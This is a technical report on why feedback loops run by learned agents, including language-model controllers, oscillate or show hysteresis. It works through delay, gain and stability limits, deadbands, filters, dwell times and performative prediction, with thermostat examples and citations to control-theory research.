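# Oscillation and hysteresis when learned agents run closed feedback loops

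## How a feedback loop comes to oscillate

Oscillation and hysteresis are two faults of systems that correct themselves. In oscillation, the controlled quantity swings back and forth around its target value. In hysteresis, the system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Both occur in governors, thermostats and autopilots, and both can occur when the controller is a learned agent. A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, by trial and error against a numerical reward. A language-model agent passes the readings as text to a large language model, which has learned to continue text, and other software carries out the action in the reply. Either kind may control a heater, a stock level or an advertising budget.

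The standard example of oscillation is a thermostat. Someone feels cold and turns it up. The heat takes time to arrive, so a few minutes later the person still feels cold and turns it up again. When all the heat arrives, the room becomes too warm, and the person overcorrects in the other direction. Each adjustment is a sensible response to how the room feels at that moment. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Anatomy of Oscillation*, traces the swings to the delay between moving the dial and feeling the difference.

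The person, the heater and the room form a closed loop because the person's actions change the readings that their next actions depend on. Åström and Murray (2008), in the standard textbook *Feedback Systems*, define a closed loop as systems connected in a cycle, each influencing the other. Running the heater on a timer, for instance, would break the cycle and make the loop open. The gain is the size of the correction per unit of error. Someone who turns the dial by two degrees for every degree of discomfort has four times the gain of someone who turns it by half a degree. The delay is the time an action takes to affect the readings. Overshoot is how far a correction carries the system past its target, and damping is whatever makes successive swings smaller. Without enough damping, the loop may end in a limit cycle, a steady oscillation that continues without any outside disturbance.

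The same lags affect automatic thermostats. The crudest design gives full heat below the target and none above it, so a tiny change in temperature around the target switches the heater between off and full heat. According to Åström and Murray, such on-off control typically makes the temperature oscillate, which is often acceptable if the swings are small. A better thermostat turns the heater off before the room reaches the target.

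A learned agent's gain is a property of its policy that nobody writes down, so an observer has to estimate it from how far the agent moves its setting for a given error. The gain may also differ between small and large errors. The arithmetic below assumes a constant gain, so for a learned agent it is a guide to behaviour near the target.

### One variable, no delay

Suppose an agent reads the error $e$ at regular steps and removes a fraction $k$ of it each time. Then

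$$e_{n+1} = e_n - k e_n = (1-k)\,e_n .$$

Every step multiplies the error by $1-k$, so the loop's behavior depends on the gain $k$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the error shrinks without changing sign, and at $k = 1$ it vanishes in a single step. Between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than one in size, so the system overshoots the target by less each time. At 2, the error alternates forever between two equal and opposite values. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the previous error, and the loop diverges.

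A gain of 2 is a large mistake that few agents would make when their readings arrive promptly. Delay lowers the stability limit to gains that look reasonable.

### What delay does

If the effect of each correction shows up one step late, the agent acts on a reading that does not yet include its previous correction, and the loop becomes $e_{n+1} = e_n - k e_{n-1}$. With $d$ steps of delay, it becomes $e_{n+1} = e_n - k e_{n-d}$. The equation is the same whether the delay is in the sensor or the heater, because only the total delay matters.

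The runs below start with a room that has been 8 degrees too cold for some time. Positive numbers mean the room is too cold, and negative numbers mean it is too warm.

| Delay $d$ | Gain $k$ | Error at steps 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.25, 0.13, −0.06, 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
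| 1 | 1 | 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8, 0, −8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 0, −4, −6, −6, −4, −1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 8, 0, −8, −16, −16, −8, 8, 24, 32 |

With a gain of 1 and no delay, the agent brings the room to its target in one step. With one step of delay, the temperature swings around the target indefinitely, and with two steps the swings grow. The cause is the same as for the person at the dial. At step 1 the room is already on target, but the agent still sees a reading 8 degrees too cold and orders the same correction again, overshooting the target.

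With one step of delay, substituting $e_n = \lambda^n$ gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + k = 0$. When $k$ exceeds ¼, the roots are a complex pair, so the error oscillates. The roots multiply to $k$, so each has magnitude $\sqrt{k}$, and the oscillations shrink by that factor at every step until the limit of $k = 1$, at which they no longer shrink.

The general case needs only slightly more. At the edge of stability the error swings with constant amplitude, turning through some angle $\omega$ per step. Such a swing changes between steps by $2\sin(\omega/2)$ times its amplitude, and the loop requires this change to equal $k$ times the amplitude of the old reading. So $k = 2\sin(\omega/2)$. The delay fixes the slowest angle that fits, $\omega = \pi/(2d+1)$, and the loop is stable exactly when

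$$0 < k < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right).$$

In *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method*, Hrabalová and Tomášek credit this limit to Levin and May, who studied delayed equations in population biology. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_n+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (1999) gives a full proof as part of a more general result.

A stable loop may still oscillate for a very long time if its gain is just below the stability limit. A stricter requirement is that the error approach zero without ever crossing it. This needs a real positive root $\lambda$, which exists only when the gain is at most $d^d/(d+1)^{d+1}$.

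| Delay $d$ | Largest gain without overshoot | Limit of stability | Steps per swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 | 42 |

The gap between the middle columns matters in practice. With two steps of delay, an agent that corrects half the error each time is well within the theoretical stability limit, but it still heats a room from 8 degrees too cold to 6 degrees too warm.

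A loop's stability depends partly on how many of the agent's steps the delay spans, so acting more often can make the loop less stable. If a heater's effect reaches the sensor 55 minutes after each decision, an agent that reads the room once an hour sees the result of every action before it takes the next, and the loop is stable at any gain below 2. If the same agent reads every five minutes, ten readings pass before an action's effect shows, and the gain has to stay below 0.149. For an agent that acts continuously, Hrabalová and Tomášek give the corresponding rule that the gain per unit of time, multiplied by the delay, must stay below π/2, or about 1.57.

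An agent can escape this limit if it tracks corrections that have not yet taken effect and acts only on the error that will remain once they do. In the equations, this restores the limit of 2, provided the agent correctly estimates the length of the delay and the size of the effect. People often neglect pending corrections, and the best-known demonstration is the beer game, a supply-chain exercise.

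Most real agents control several interacting quantities. Matsunaga analyses two variables where correcting either one also changes the other, with opposite signs in the two directions. This coupling, measured as an angle, further lowers the largest stable gain. With one step of delay, an angle of 30 degrees reduces it from 1 to 0.68. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting oscillations in complex networks with delayed feedback*, found the same tendency in much larger systems. They modelled 100 interacting species, each held back by its own past numbers, and derived the delay at which the populations begin to oscillate. This critical delay was shorter when there were more connections between species. They then programmed the equations into an electronic circuit and raised the delay until its voltage oscillated. Oscillation began at a delay between 0.16 and 0.18 time units in the sparsest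 network, where the prediction was about 0.18, and between 0.08 and 0.10 in the densest, where it was 0.09. Since the circuit ran the model's own equations, the agreement supports the mathematics of the threshold but provides little evidence about real ecosystems.

### Why swings stop growing

In the linear loop, swings grow without end when the gain is above the limit. Heaters and budgets have maximum settings, which can hold the swings to a fixed size. In the worst case from the first table, the gain is 1 and the delay is two steps. If no single correction can exceed 4 degrees, the error runs 8, 4, 0, −4, −8, −8, −4, 0, 4, 8, 8, and repeats every ten steps. If the room starts only 1 degree off, the swings grow until they peak at 8 degrees. If it starts 20 degrees off, they shrink to the same peak.

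This is a limit cycle in the strict sense, because the loop sets the size of the swing whatever the starting point. Åström and Murray show the same behaviour in an electronic oscillator and in a model of hares and lynxes, where each population's rises and falls follow the other's. The cap in the example could be the heater's maximum or a guardrail, which is a fixed limit on an agent's actions that something outside the model enforces. A guardrail keeps the swings bounded but does not stop them.

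### Negative and positive feedback

The loops so far have used negative feedback, which pushes a deviation back towards the target. Positive feedback enlarges the deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. In the one-variable loop, positive feedback corresponds to a negative $k$. The multiplier $1-k$ then exceeds one, so the error grows without changing sign. Because the loop never overshoots the target, it doesn't produce a simple cycle. Åström and Murray point out that saturation usually halts the growth.

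Positive feedback with saturation produces memory. Suppose a quantity is multiplied by 1.5 at every step and cannot leave the range from −10 to 10. It ends at 10 if it starts at 0.1, and at −10 if it starts at −0.1. Suppose also that a constant outside push is added at each step. A system resting at 10 stays there until the push drops below −5, and then it falls to −10. It stays at −10 when the push is removed, and returns to 10 only if the push rises above 5. For any push between −5 and 5, the system can rest at either end, depending on its history.

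Engineers build in switching hysteresis on purpose by giving a switch separate thresholds for on and off. This keeps small fluctuations near a single threshold from causing chattering, the rapid switching of the control action from one step to the next. A deadband, a range of error within which the controller leaves its action unchanged, serves a related purpose. When nobody planned the system's memory, this report calls it path dependence, meaning that the same present conditions lead to different outcomes depending on what came before.

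### The cost of chasing noise

An agent can also do harm when there is nothing to correct. Suppose the process already averages exactly on target, and each result differs from the setting by an independent random amount $\varepsilon_n$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Left alone, the output has variance $\sigma^2$. Now let the agent move the setting after every result by $k$ times the last deviation, in the opposite direction. Write $s_n$ for the setting and $y_n = s_n + \varepsilon_n$ for the result, both measured from the target. Then

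$$s_{n+1} = s_n - k y_n = (1-k)\,s_n - k\,\varepsilon_n .$$

In the long run the variance $V$ of the setting no longer changes, so $V = (1-k)^2 V + k^2\sigma^2$, which gives $V = k\sigma^2/(2-k)$. The result carries this variance on top of its own noise:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \sigma^2 + \frac{k\,\sigma^2}{2-k} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{2-k} .$$

A gain of 0.2 adds about 11 per cent to the variance. Full correction, $k = 1$, doubles it, and $k = 1.5$ quadruples it. Delay increases the variance further. With one step of delay, the same calculation gives $2\sigma^2/((1-k)(2+k))$, so a gain of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 6.9, compared with 1.8 without delay.

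The case $k = 1$ has a well-known physical demonstration. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who credited the idea to Lloyd Nelson, had people drop marbles through a funnel onto a target. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, lists four rules for aiming the funnel. Rule 1 leaves it alone. Rule 2 moves it from its current position by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction, which is the loop above with $k = 1$. Rule 3 makes the same correction but measures it from the target, and rule 4 places the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed. *Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, cites Deming's book for the result that rule 2 doubles the variance of rule 1. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* also gives $\sigma^2$ for rule 1 and $2\sigma^2$ for rule 2. Rules 3 and 4 have no stable variance. Under rule 3 the marbles land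 on alternate sides of the target, farther and farther out, and under rule 4 their landing points follow a random walk.

The Deming Institute calls such adjustments "tampering". Georgantzas and Orsini return to the thermostat for an example. One person walks into a conference room from a warm hallway, feels hot and turns the heating down. The next arrives during a cool spell and turns it up. By evening the room's temperature has varied more than it would have if nobody had touched the dial.

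Shraim (2018), in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, tried it with students and a toy catapult. With the settings fixed, the control limits, the statistical bounds for ordinary variation, were 11.1 inches apart. When the students could adjust the catapult to hit 80 inches, the limits were 28.1 inches apart, or 2.5 times as wide. The limits are calculated from the differences between successive launches, and Rule 2 would widen them by a factor of about 1.7. The students could change the rubber band, the elevation and the seat together, so they may have overcorrected or simply added new variation. In this one small class exercise, the spread grew as the theory predicts, but by more than the predicted amount.

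The funnel experiment assumes that the process never drifts. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the situations in which control raises the variance are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. The objection is sound, as the loop above shows if the process also drifts by a small random amount each step. Without correction, the drift accumulates and the variance grows without limit. If the typical drift per step is a tenth of the noise, the best gain is about 0.1. If drift and noise are equal, it is about 0.62. In both cases, an agent that corrects fully after every reading corrects too much, but it still does better than one that never corrects.

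### Four patterns that look alike

A jagged record from a loop can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Pattern | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Negative feedback with too much gain for its delay | The swing keeps a regular period and continues without noise |
| Chasing noise | Corrections to random variation | The spread narrows when the agent's setting stays fixed |
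| Path dependence | Positive feedback, or memory in the agent or its surroundings | The same conditions, reached from different sides, give different outcomes |
| Run-to-run variation | Chance in the agent or its surroundings | Runs from an identical start differ |

Oscillation and chasing noise are the easiest pair to confuse. Under the correction rule above, neighbouring results have a correlation of $-k/2$, so a high reading tends to precede a low one and the plot zigzags. Without delay, however, this correlation fades quickly as results get further apart. At $k = 1$, results two or more steps apart are uncorrelated, whereas a true oscillation repeats at a regular period. The two can also occur together, because a loop near the limit of stability has so little damping that ordinary noise keeps restarting swings that would otherwise die away.

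Run-to-run variation means differences between repeated runs that start from the same conditions. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same agent with the same prompt may hold a room steady at 20 degrees in one run and at 22 in the next. This variation can be mistaken for oscillation. Averaging the runs can hide real oscillation, because if ten runs all swing by 8 degrees but are at different points in their cycles, their mean can look almost flat.

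Path dependence is harder to establish. A language-model agent that keeps its earlier readings and replies in its prompt has an obvious source of memory, but if one run starts and ends warm and another starts and ends cool, the difference may be due to chance. Establishing path dependence requires repeated runs from each starting condition, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread within each.

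## What theory says about deadbands, damping and switching

Engineers have several remedies for loops that oscillate, and each has a drawback. Some limit how far, how fast or how often the controller may act, and others change the reading it acts on. Software around a learned agent can apply nearly all of them without retraining the agent.

### Smaller and slower corrections

Lowering the gain is the most direct remedy. With two steps of delay, the loop from the previous section doesn't overshoot at gains of 0.148 or below. But a low gain also weakens the response to a constant disturbance. If a room loses $w$ degrees at every step, the error settles where the correction matches the loss, at $w/k$. A loss of half a degree per step leaves the room 1 degree too cold at a gain of 0.5 and 3.4 degrees too cold at 0.148.

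Åström and Murray show the same trade-off by simulating a process with three successive lags and a controller that acts in proportion to the error. Their gains are on a different scale from $k$. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 left the process 50, 33 and 17 per cent short of the requested change. Each increase also made the response more oscillatory, and at a gain of 8 the loop became unstable. Integral action, which keeps adding to the correction while an error remains, removes the shortfall, but it too causes oscillation if its gain is high.

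A rate limit caps how far the setting may move in one step. The 4-degree cap in the previous section held the swings of an unstable loop to a peak of 8 degrees. The peak is proportional to the cap, so a 1-degree cap would hold it to 2 degrees. However, a room 8 degrees too cold would then need eight steps to reach its target instead of one. If cold weather takes 1.5 degrees out of the room at every step, the room never reaches its target. Developers can also discourage abrupt changes by a reinforcement-learning agent by penalising them during training, which a later section covers.

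A deadband mainly keeps the controller from reacting to noise. If the band extends two standard deviations of the noise on either side of the target, and the process is on target, only about 5 per cent of readings lead to a correction. However, the error can stay anywhere inside the band indefinitely. A deadband also doesn't reduce excessive gain once the error is outside it. In the previous section's run with a gain of 1 and two steps of delay, a deadband of ±1 degree would leave every number unchanged, since the only reading inside the band is 0, which needs no correction anyway. A loop with too much gain can therefore look calm for a long time, until a disturbance pushes the error out of the band and the loop starts to oscillate.

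### An on-off heater with two thresholds

Switching hysteresis suits a controller with only two settings. Suppose a room warms at rate $r$ with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The controller turns the heater off when the room is $h$ above target and on when it is $h$ below. Each command takes effect after a delay $\tau$.

When the rising temperature reaches $+h$, the controller signals the heater to turn off, but the room keeps warming for a time $\tau$ and peaks at $h + r\tau$. It then cools to $-h$, where the controller signals the heater to turn on, and keeps cooling for $\tau$ to a minimum of $-(h + r\tau)$. The swing from minimum to maximum is therefore $2h + 2r\tau$. The temperature covers that distance twice per cycle at rate $r$, so the period is $4h/r + 4\tau$.

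With a rate of 0.5 °C per minute and a delay of 2 minutes, the formulas give:

| Thresholds | Swing (°C) | Period (minutes) | Switches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| ±0.5 °C | 3 | 12 | 10 |
| ±1 °C | 4 | 16 | 7.5 |
| ±2 °C | 6 | 24 | 5 |

Setting the thresholds further apart makes the heater switch less often, but the temperature swings more widely and still cycles. No choice of thresholds can hold the temperature steady, because this heater can only warm the room or let it cool. A heater with intermediate settings could hold a steady temperature.

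The gap between thresholds matters most when the delay is short. With a single threshold and no delay, the formulas give a swing and a period of zero, which means the system chatters, switching as fast as the hardware allows. *Stability of Periodic Solutions for Hysteresis-Delay Differential Equations* (Gurevich and Ron, 2017) proves that two separate thresholds prevent this for a broad class of systems, including ones whose motion depends on their past state. The system moves from one threshold to the other at a limited speed, so it can switch only a finite number of times in any finite stretch of time.

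In hardware, as in theory, delay makes a system swing wider than its switching thresholds suggest. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) describes a motor-driven gear system with thresholds at ±0.1 radians per second. Because of delay in the control system, it actually switched at ±0.2. The limit cycle had almost no drift.

### Filters and forecasts

A low-pass filter lets slow changes in the readings through and suppresses fast ones. The simplest version averages the last $N$ readings. If each reading has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the agent reacts to less noise. But the averaged readings have a mean age of $(N-1)/2$ steps, which acts as a delay.

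The stability limit follows from the same argument as before. A swing that turns through an angle $\omega$ per step emerges from the average $(N-1)/2$ steps late and smaller by a factor of $\sin(N\omega/2)/(N\sin(\omega/2))$. The slowest angle that fits the loop is $\omega = \pi/N$, so without any other delay the loop is stable when

$$0 < k < 2N\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2N}\right).$$

| Readings averaged | Remaining noise | Added delay (steps) | Largest stable gain |
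|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 58% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 45% | 2 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 32% | 4.5 | 0.49 |

At a gain of 1, the unfiltered agent reaches its target in a single step. If the same agent acts on the average of its last five readings, it overshoots, and the swings keep growing. A room that has been 8 degrees too cold for some time then goes through these temperatures, in degrees below target: 8, 0, −6.4, −9.9, −9.9, −6.2, 0.3, 6.7, 10.5. An engineer who adds a filter to reduce oscillation may therefore have to lower the gain as well. A later section describes a live test in which Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tried both filters and deadbands.

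Derivative action adds damping by making the controller respond to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. If a room is still cold but warming quickly, the controller reduces the heat before the room reaches the target. Åström and Murray show that this amounts to acting on a forecast that extends the current trend in a straight line. In their simulation, an oscillating loop became steadily more damped as they raised the derivative gain.

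The forecast magnifies noise, however, because it depends on the small difference between two noisy readings. Extending the trend between the last two readings by $m$ steps multiplies the noise variance by $(1+m)^2 + m^2$, so a forecast two steps ahead has 3.6 times the noise standard deviation of a single reading. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, where 94.4 per cent of the controllers used only proportional and integral action and only 3.7 per cent added the derivative term. They note that temperature control is one of the better uses for the derivative term because the sensors have little noise. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, say that filtering the derivative term is essential, although the filter brings back some of the lag that the forecast was meant to overcome.

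An agent can forecast better by counting the corrections that have not yet shown up in its readings, as the previous section described. The classic version of this method is the Smith predictor. In the unstable run above, with a gain of 1 and two steps of delay, the agent could subtract its last two corrections from the old reading before acting. The error would then run 8, 0, 0, 0. If the agent wrongly assumed one step of delay and subtracted only its last correction, the error would run 8, 0, 0, −8, 0, −8, 8, −8, 16 and continue to grow. At a gain of 0.5, the error would still shrink to zero despite the same mistake, so a moderate gain protects against a wrong estimate of the delay.

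The heater benefits in the same way. With thresholds of ±0.5 °C applied to a perfect forecast, the temperature swing falls from 3 °C to 1 °C. The period falls from 12 minutes to 4, so the heater switches three times as often.

### Minimum time between switches

A minimum time between switches, or dwell time, limits wear on equipment, but a long one makes the room's temperature swing much more widely. With a single threshold and a minimum of 10 minutes between switches, the temperature moves 5 degrees in each direction. The rule also makes the average temperature path-dependent: it can settle anywhere from 1.5 degrees below the target to 1.5 degrees above, depending on how the cycle began.

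Dwell time matters more when an agent switches between whole controllers, because two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when the agent alternates between them. A stable controller may let a deviation grow before shrinking it. If the agent always switches while the deviation is still growing, the deviation never shrinks.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a simple condition that prevents this. Suppose that $t$ steps after a switch, each controller guarantees a deviation of at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times its starting size, plus a fixed allowance for outside disturbances. Here $\kappa$ is the largest temporary enlargement and $\rho$, which is below 1, is the rate of decay. The deviation stays bounded if the agent keeps each controller for at least $T$ steps, where

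$$\kappa\rho^T < 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad T > \frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\rho)} .$$

For example, suppose each controller shrinks deviations by 10 per cent per step in the long run but may triple them first. The agent must then keep each controller for at least 11 steps. If it switches every five steps, the deviation could grow by as much as 77 per cent between switches.

Waiting only just long enough between switches gives a weak guarantee. Disturbances accumulate over successive switches, so the proof multiplies the allowance for them by $1/(1-\kappa\rho^T)$, which is about 17 with a wait of 11 steps and 1.6 with a wait of 20. With a long wait, however, the agent has to keep a badly chosen controller until the wait ends.

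The rule also assumes that $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are known. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) uses bounds instead of exact values to derive a minimum wait for linear systems whose dynamics are initially unknown. The wait depends on both the outgoing and the incoming controller, and is longer when the outgoing controller has a slower guaranteed decay rate.

### A language model above a conventional controller

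In most of the theory for loops containing a language model, the model does not make the fast corrections. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys this work and organises it around two timescales. A conventional controller acts every few milliseconds, while the language model assesses the situation every few seconds or minutes and resets the controller's parameters, such as its target, gain or limits. The parameters stay fixed until the next successful call.

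This arrangement turns many of the model's faults into problems that control engineers already know how to analyse. The model's response time acts as a delay. A failed call is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its old parameters. Because the model writes numbers as text, its settings come in discrete steps, like the readings of a digital sensor. Du and Chan treat a hallucination, a plausible but wrong answer, as a disturbance. They write the parameters as the ideal values plus an error and ask how far that error can push the system.

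Their answer relies on input-to-state stability. A system has this property if its deviation never exceeds the sum of two amounts. One depends on where the system started and fades with time. The other depends only on the largest disturbance so far. The loop from the previous section is an example. If a disturbance of at most $W$ hits it at every step, and the gain is between 0 and 1, then

$$|e_n| \le (1-k)^n\,|e_0| + \frac{W}{k} .$$

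Suppose a language model chooses a thermostat's set temperature, and at each step the thermostat removes half the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature ($k = 0.5$). If the model's choice is always within 2 degrees of the ideal, its error changes each correction by at most 1 degree ($W = 1$). The room then ends up within 2 degrees of the ideal temperature, whatever pattern the model's errors follow.

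Du and Chan generalise this into a condition for any such system. If the conventional loop is input-to-state stable under ideal parameters and the model's error is bounded, then the combined system's deviation is also bounded. The bound on the deviation grows with the model's error and the time between calls. They describe this as a design template rather than a theorem, because the assumptions have to be established for each application.

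A loop can meet this condition and still oscillate. If the model alternates between setting the temperature 2 degrees too high and 2 degrees too low, the room temperature rises and falls with it, always within the bound. Input-to-state stability only limits the size of the swings, so damping has to come from the other remedies.

Formal guarantees weaken as the model gets more direct control of the actuators. LLM4PLC, at one end of Du and Chan's scale, uses a language model to write code for industrial controllers and verifies the code before it runs. SayCan, in the middle, lets a model choose among a robot's skills but restricts it to those judged feasible at that moment. RT-2, at the other end, is a model that outputs robot actions directly, with essentially no formal guarantee. Across the field, Du and Chan found almost no stability proofs for loops that include a language model, and no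 benchmark that scores stability when the model makes errors.

### Agents that change their own controller

Resetting a target changes less of a control system than replacing the controller does. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) classify agents by how much of the control system they may change while it runs. They call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy. An ordinary thermostat is autonomous because it runs without help, but it has no agency because its rule is fixed.

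| Level | What the agent may change | Example for a heated room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A thermostat with a fixed rule |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | It adjusts its gain from experience |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses | It switches between a daytime and a night-time controller |
| 4 | How the parts fit together | It adds a weather forecast to the control process |
| 5 | The goal itself | It decides to favour low energy use over comfort |

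Each level includes the powers of the ones below it, and dwell time becomes necessary at Level 3. Eslami and Yu assign each controller a measure of distance from the target, similar to stored energy, that decays at a rate of at least $\gamma$ while the controller runs. A switch may multiply the measure by at most $\nu$. The system then settles if the average time between switches exceeds $\ln\nu/\gamma$.

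Adaptation and delay both lengthen the required wait. If the agent adjusts its parameters at a rate of up to $\rho$ (not the decay factor above), the decay slows from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - L\rho$, where $L$ is the system's sensitivity to such changes. A total delay of $\bar\tau$ slows it by a further $\beta\bar\tau$, where $\beta$ is the sensitivity to delay. Eslami and Yu combine these terms into a stability budget. For an agent that adapts, switches and responds late, the condition is

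$$\gamma > L\rho + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a},$$

where $\tau_a$ is the average time between switches. Rearranging the process and revising the goal each add another term to the right-hand side. An agent may therefore adapt quickly or switch often, but doing both can exceed the budget even when either alone would be safe. If several agents control different terms, none of them can check the whole sum by itself.

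In their simulated example, $\gamma$ is 0.609 per second and $\nu$ is 2.2, so the average time between switches must exceed 1.3 seconds when there is no delay or adaptation. With $\beta = 2.5$, a delay of 0.2 seconds raises this minimum to 7.2 seconds, and if the delay exceeds 0.24 seconds, no switching rate satisfies the condition. A language model usually takes longer than that to answer, but the simulated system reacts within seconds, and one that reacted a thousand times more slowly would tolerate a thousand times the delay.

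The simulations agree only roughly with the theory. For the system without delay, Eslami and Yu report the observed edge of stability as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. The higher figure would contradict the theorem, which guarantees stability above 1.3 seconds. To test the full budget, they ran one case comfortably within it, which settled, and one that exceeded it more than eightfold, which diverged. These results provide little evidence about systems close to the limit. Neither simulation contains a language model. The "agent" is a pair of formulas that switch controllers according to the system's state and adjust one parameter.

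Eslami and Yu also show how switching hysteresis can enforce a dwell time, or minimum wait between switches. The agent keeps a score comparing two controllers and switches only when the score passes $+h$ or $-h$. If the score changes by no more than $M$ per unit of time, at least $2h/M$ must pass between switches. For the heater, the score is the temperature and $M$ is $r$. The proof requires the score to change smoothly, but a language model's stated preference can reverse completely from one call to the next. Hysteresis alone then guarantees no minimum wait.

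### Who guarantees that the error is bounded?

Both frameworks assume bounds that nobody has established for a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their constants may be hard to verify when a language model is part of the decision process, and they leave out errors of interpretation. According to Du and Chan, a hallucination is not yet a bounded disturbance, because a model can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and its output probabilities do not give the true error rate.

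Their formal condition is also weaker than a firm limit on error, since it only makes large errors improbable. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit on each call, and the system calls it once a minute, it will exceed the limit about 14 times a day. Each time, the wrong setting stays in place until the next successful call.

The bound must also hold however far the system is from its target. Models may make worse decisions in unfamiliar conditions, and large deviations are often unfamiliar. Suppose that in the loop with a gain of 0.5, the model's mistakes push the room away from its target by more than half the current deviation at every step. The mistakes then outweigh the corrections and the deviation grows, but tests near the target would not reveal this.

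Du and Chan regard conformal prediction as the most direct route to a statistical bound. This method returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The size of the set is calculated from a sample of solved cases so that it contains the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. The guarantee depends on later cases producing scores like those in the sample.

That condition can fail even when the task stays the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated the method at one numerical precision and temperature and used it at others. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible answers. On MMLU-Pro questions, the answer sets contained the right answer 90.2 per cent of the time when the settings matched. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9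 per cent and the worst result was 50.8 per cent. The effect varied widely between models and tasks, and some mismatches produced sets that were larger than necessary.

The eight models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023 to early 2025, so the drop may be a different size in the strongest models of late 2026. For any model, though, the usual guarantee no longer applies once a change of settings alters its scores. Doula and Mühlhäuser restore the guarantee by calibrating under each setting they include and keeping the most cautious threshold, so it holds only for those settings. Closed loops add a further difficulty, because an agent's own actions change the cases it meets next, which does not happen in their multiple-choice tests.

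A guardrail gives a firmer bound than any of these statistics. If software rejects every set temperature outside 18 to 22 degrees, and the ideal temperature lies in that range, the model cannot be wrong by more than 4 degrees. A timer can likewise enforce the dwell time, however abruptly the model's output changes. Engineers then need to show that the conventional controller is stable at every setting the guardrail allows, which they can do with classical methods before connecting the model. The model could still oscillate under all these conditions, by moving the set temperature from 18 to 22 degrees and back each time the timer allowed.

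## Models of recommendation, retraining and route advice

The controllers in the previous section acted on machines, but many learned agents act on people, who change what they do in response to a forecast or recommendation. If a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers fill it, and the new traffic becomes the data for the next report.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling from self-negating loops and give a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

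Self-negating predictions can oscillate. If a hospital retrains its readmission model on patients it has just helped with follow-up care, those patients appear to be at low risk. The hospital then stops the follow-up care, and readmissions rise again.

### A forecast that moves its target

Suppose a clinic publishes a forecast of $\theta$ minutes for its waiting time, and the average wait then turns out to be $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. A negative $\varepsilon$ means that a long forecast keeps people away. After each round the clinic refits the forecast to the latest waits. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is their mean, so

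$$\theta_{n+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\,\theta_n .$$

With $\mu = 10$ and a first forecast of 0, the loop runs as follows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Forecasts at rounds 0 to 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0, 10, 2, 8.4, 3.28, 7.38 | Settles near 5.56 |
| −1.2 | 0, 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88, 15.86 | Swings grow |
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.38 | Rises to 20 |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68, 74.42 | Rises without limit |

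A forecast is stable if it equals the wait it produces, which happens at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. Each refit multiplies the distance from that point by $\varepsilon$. This is the one-variable loop without delay from the first section, with a gain of $1-\varepsilon$. The first two rows have gains of 1.8 and 2.2, on either side of the limit of 2. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the forecast drifts in one direction instead of alternating. A real wait can't fall below zero, so the second row would alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

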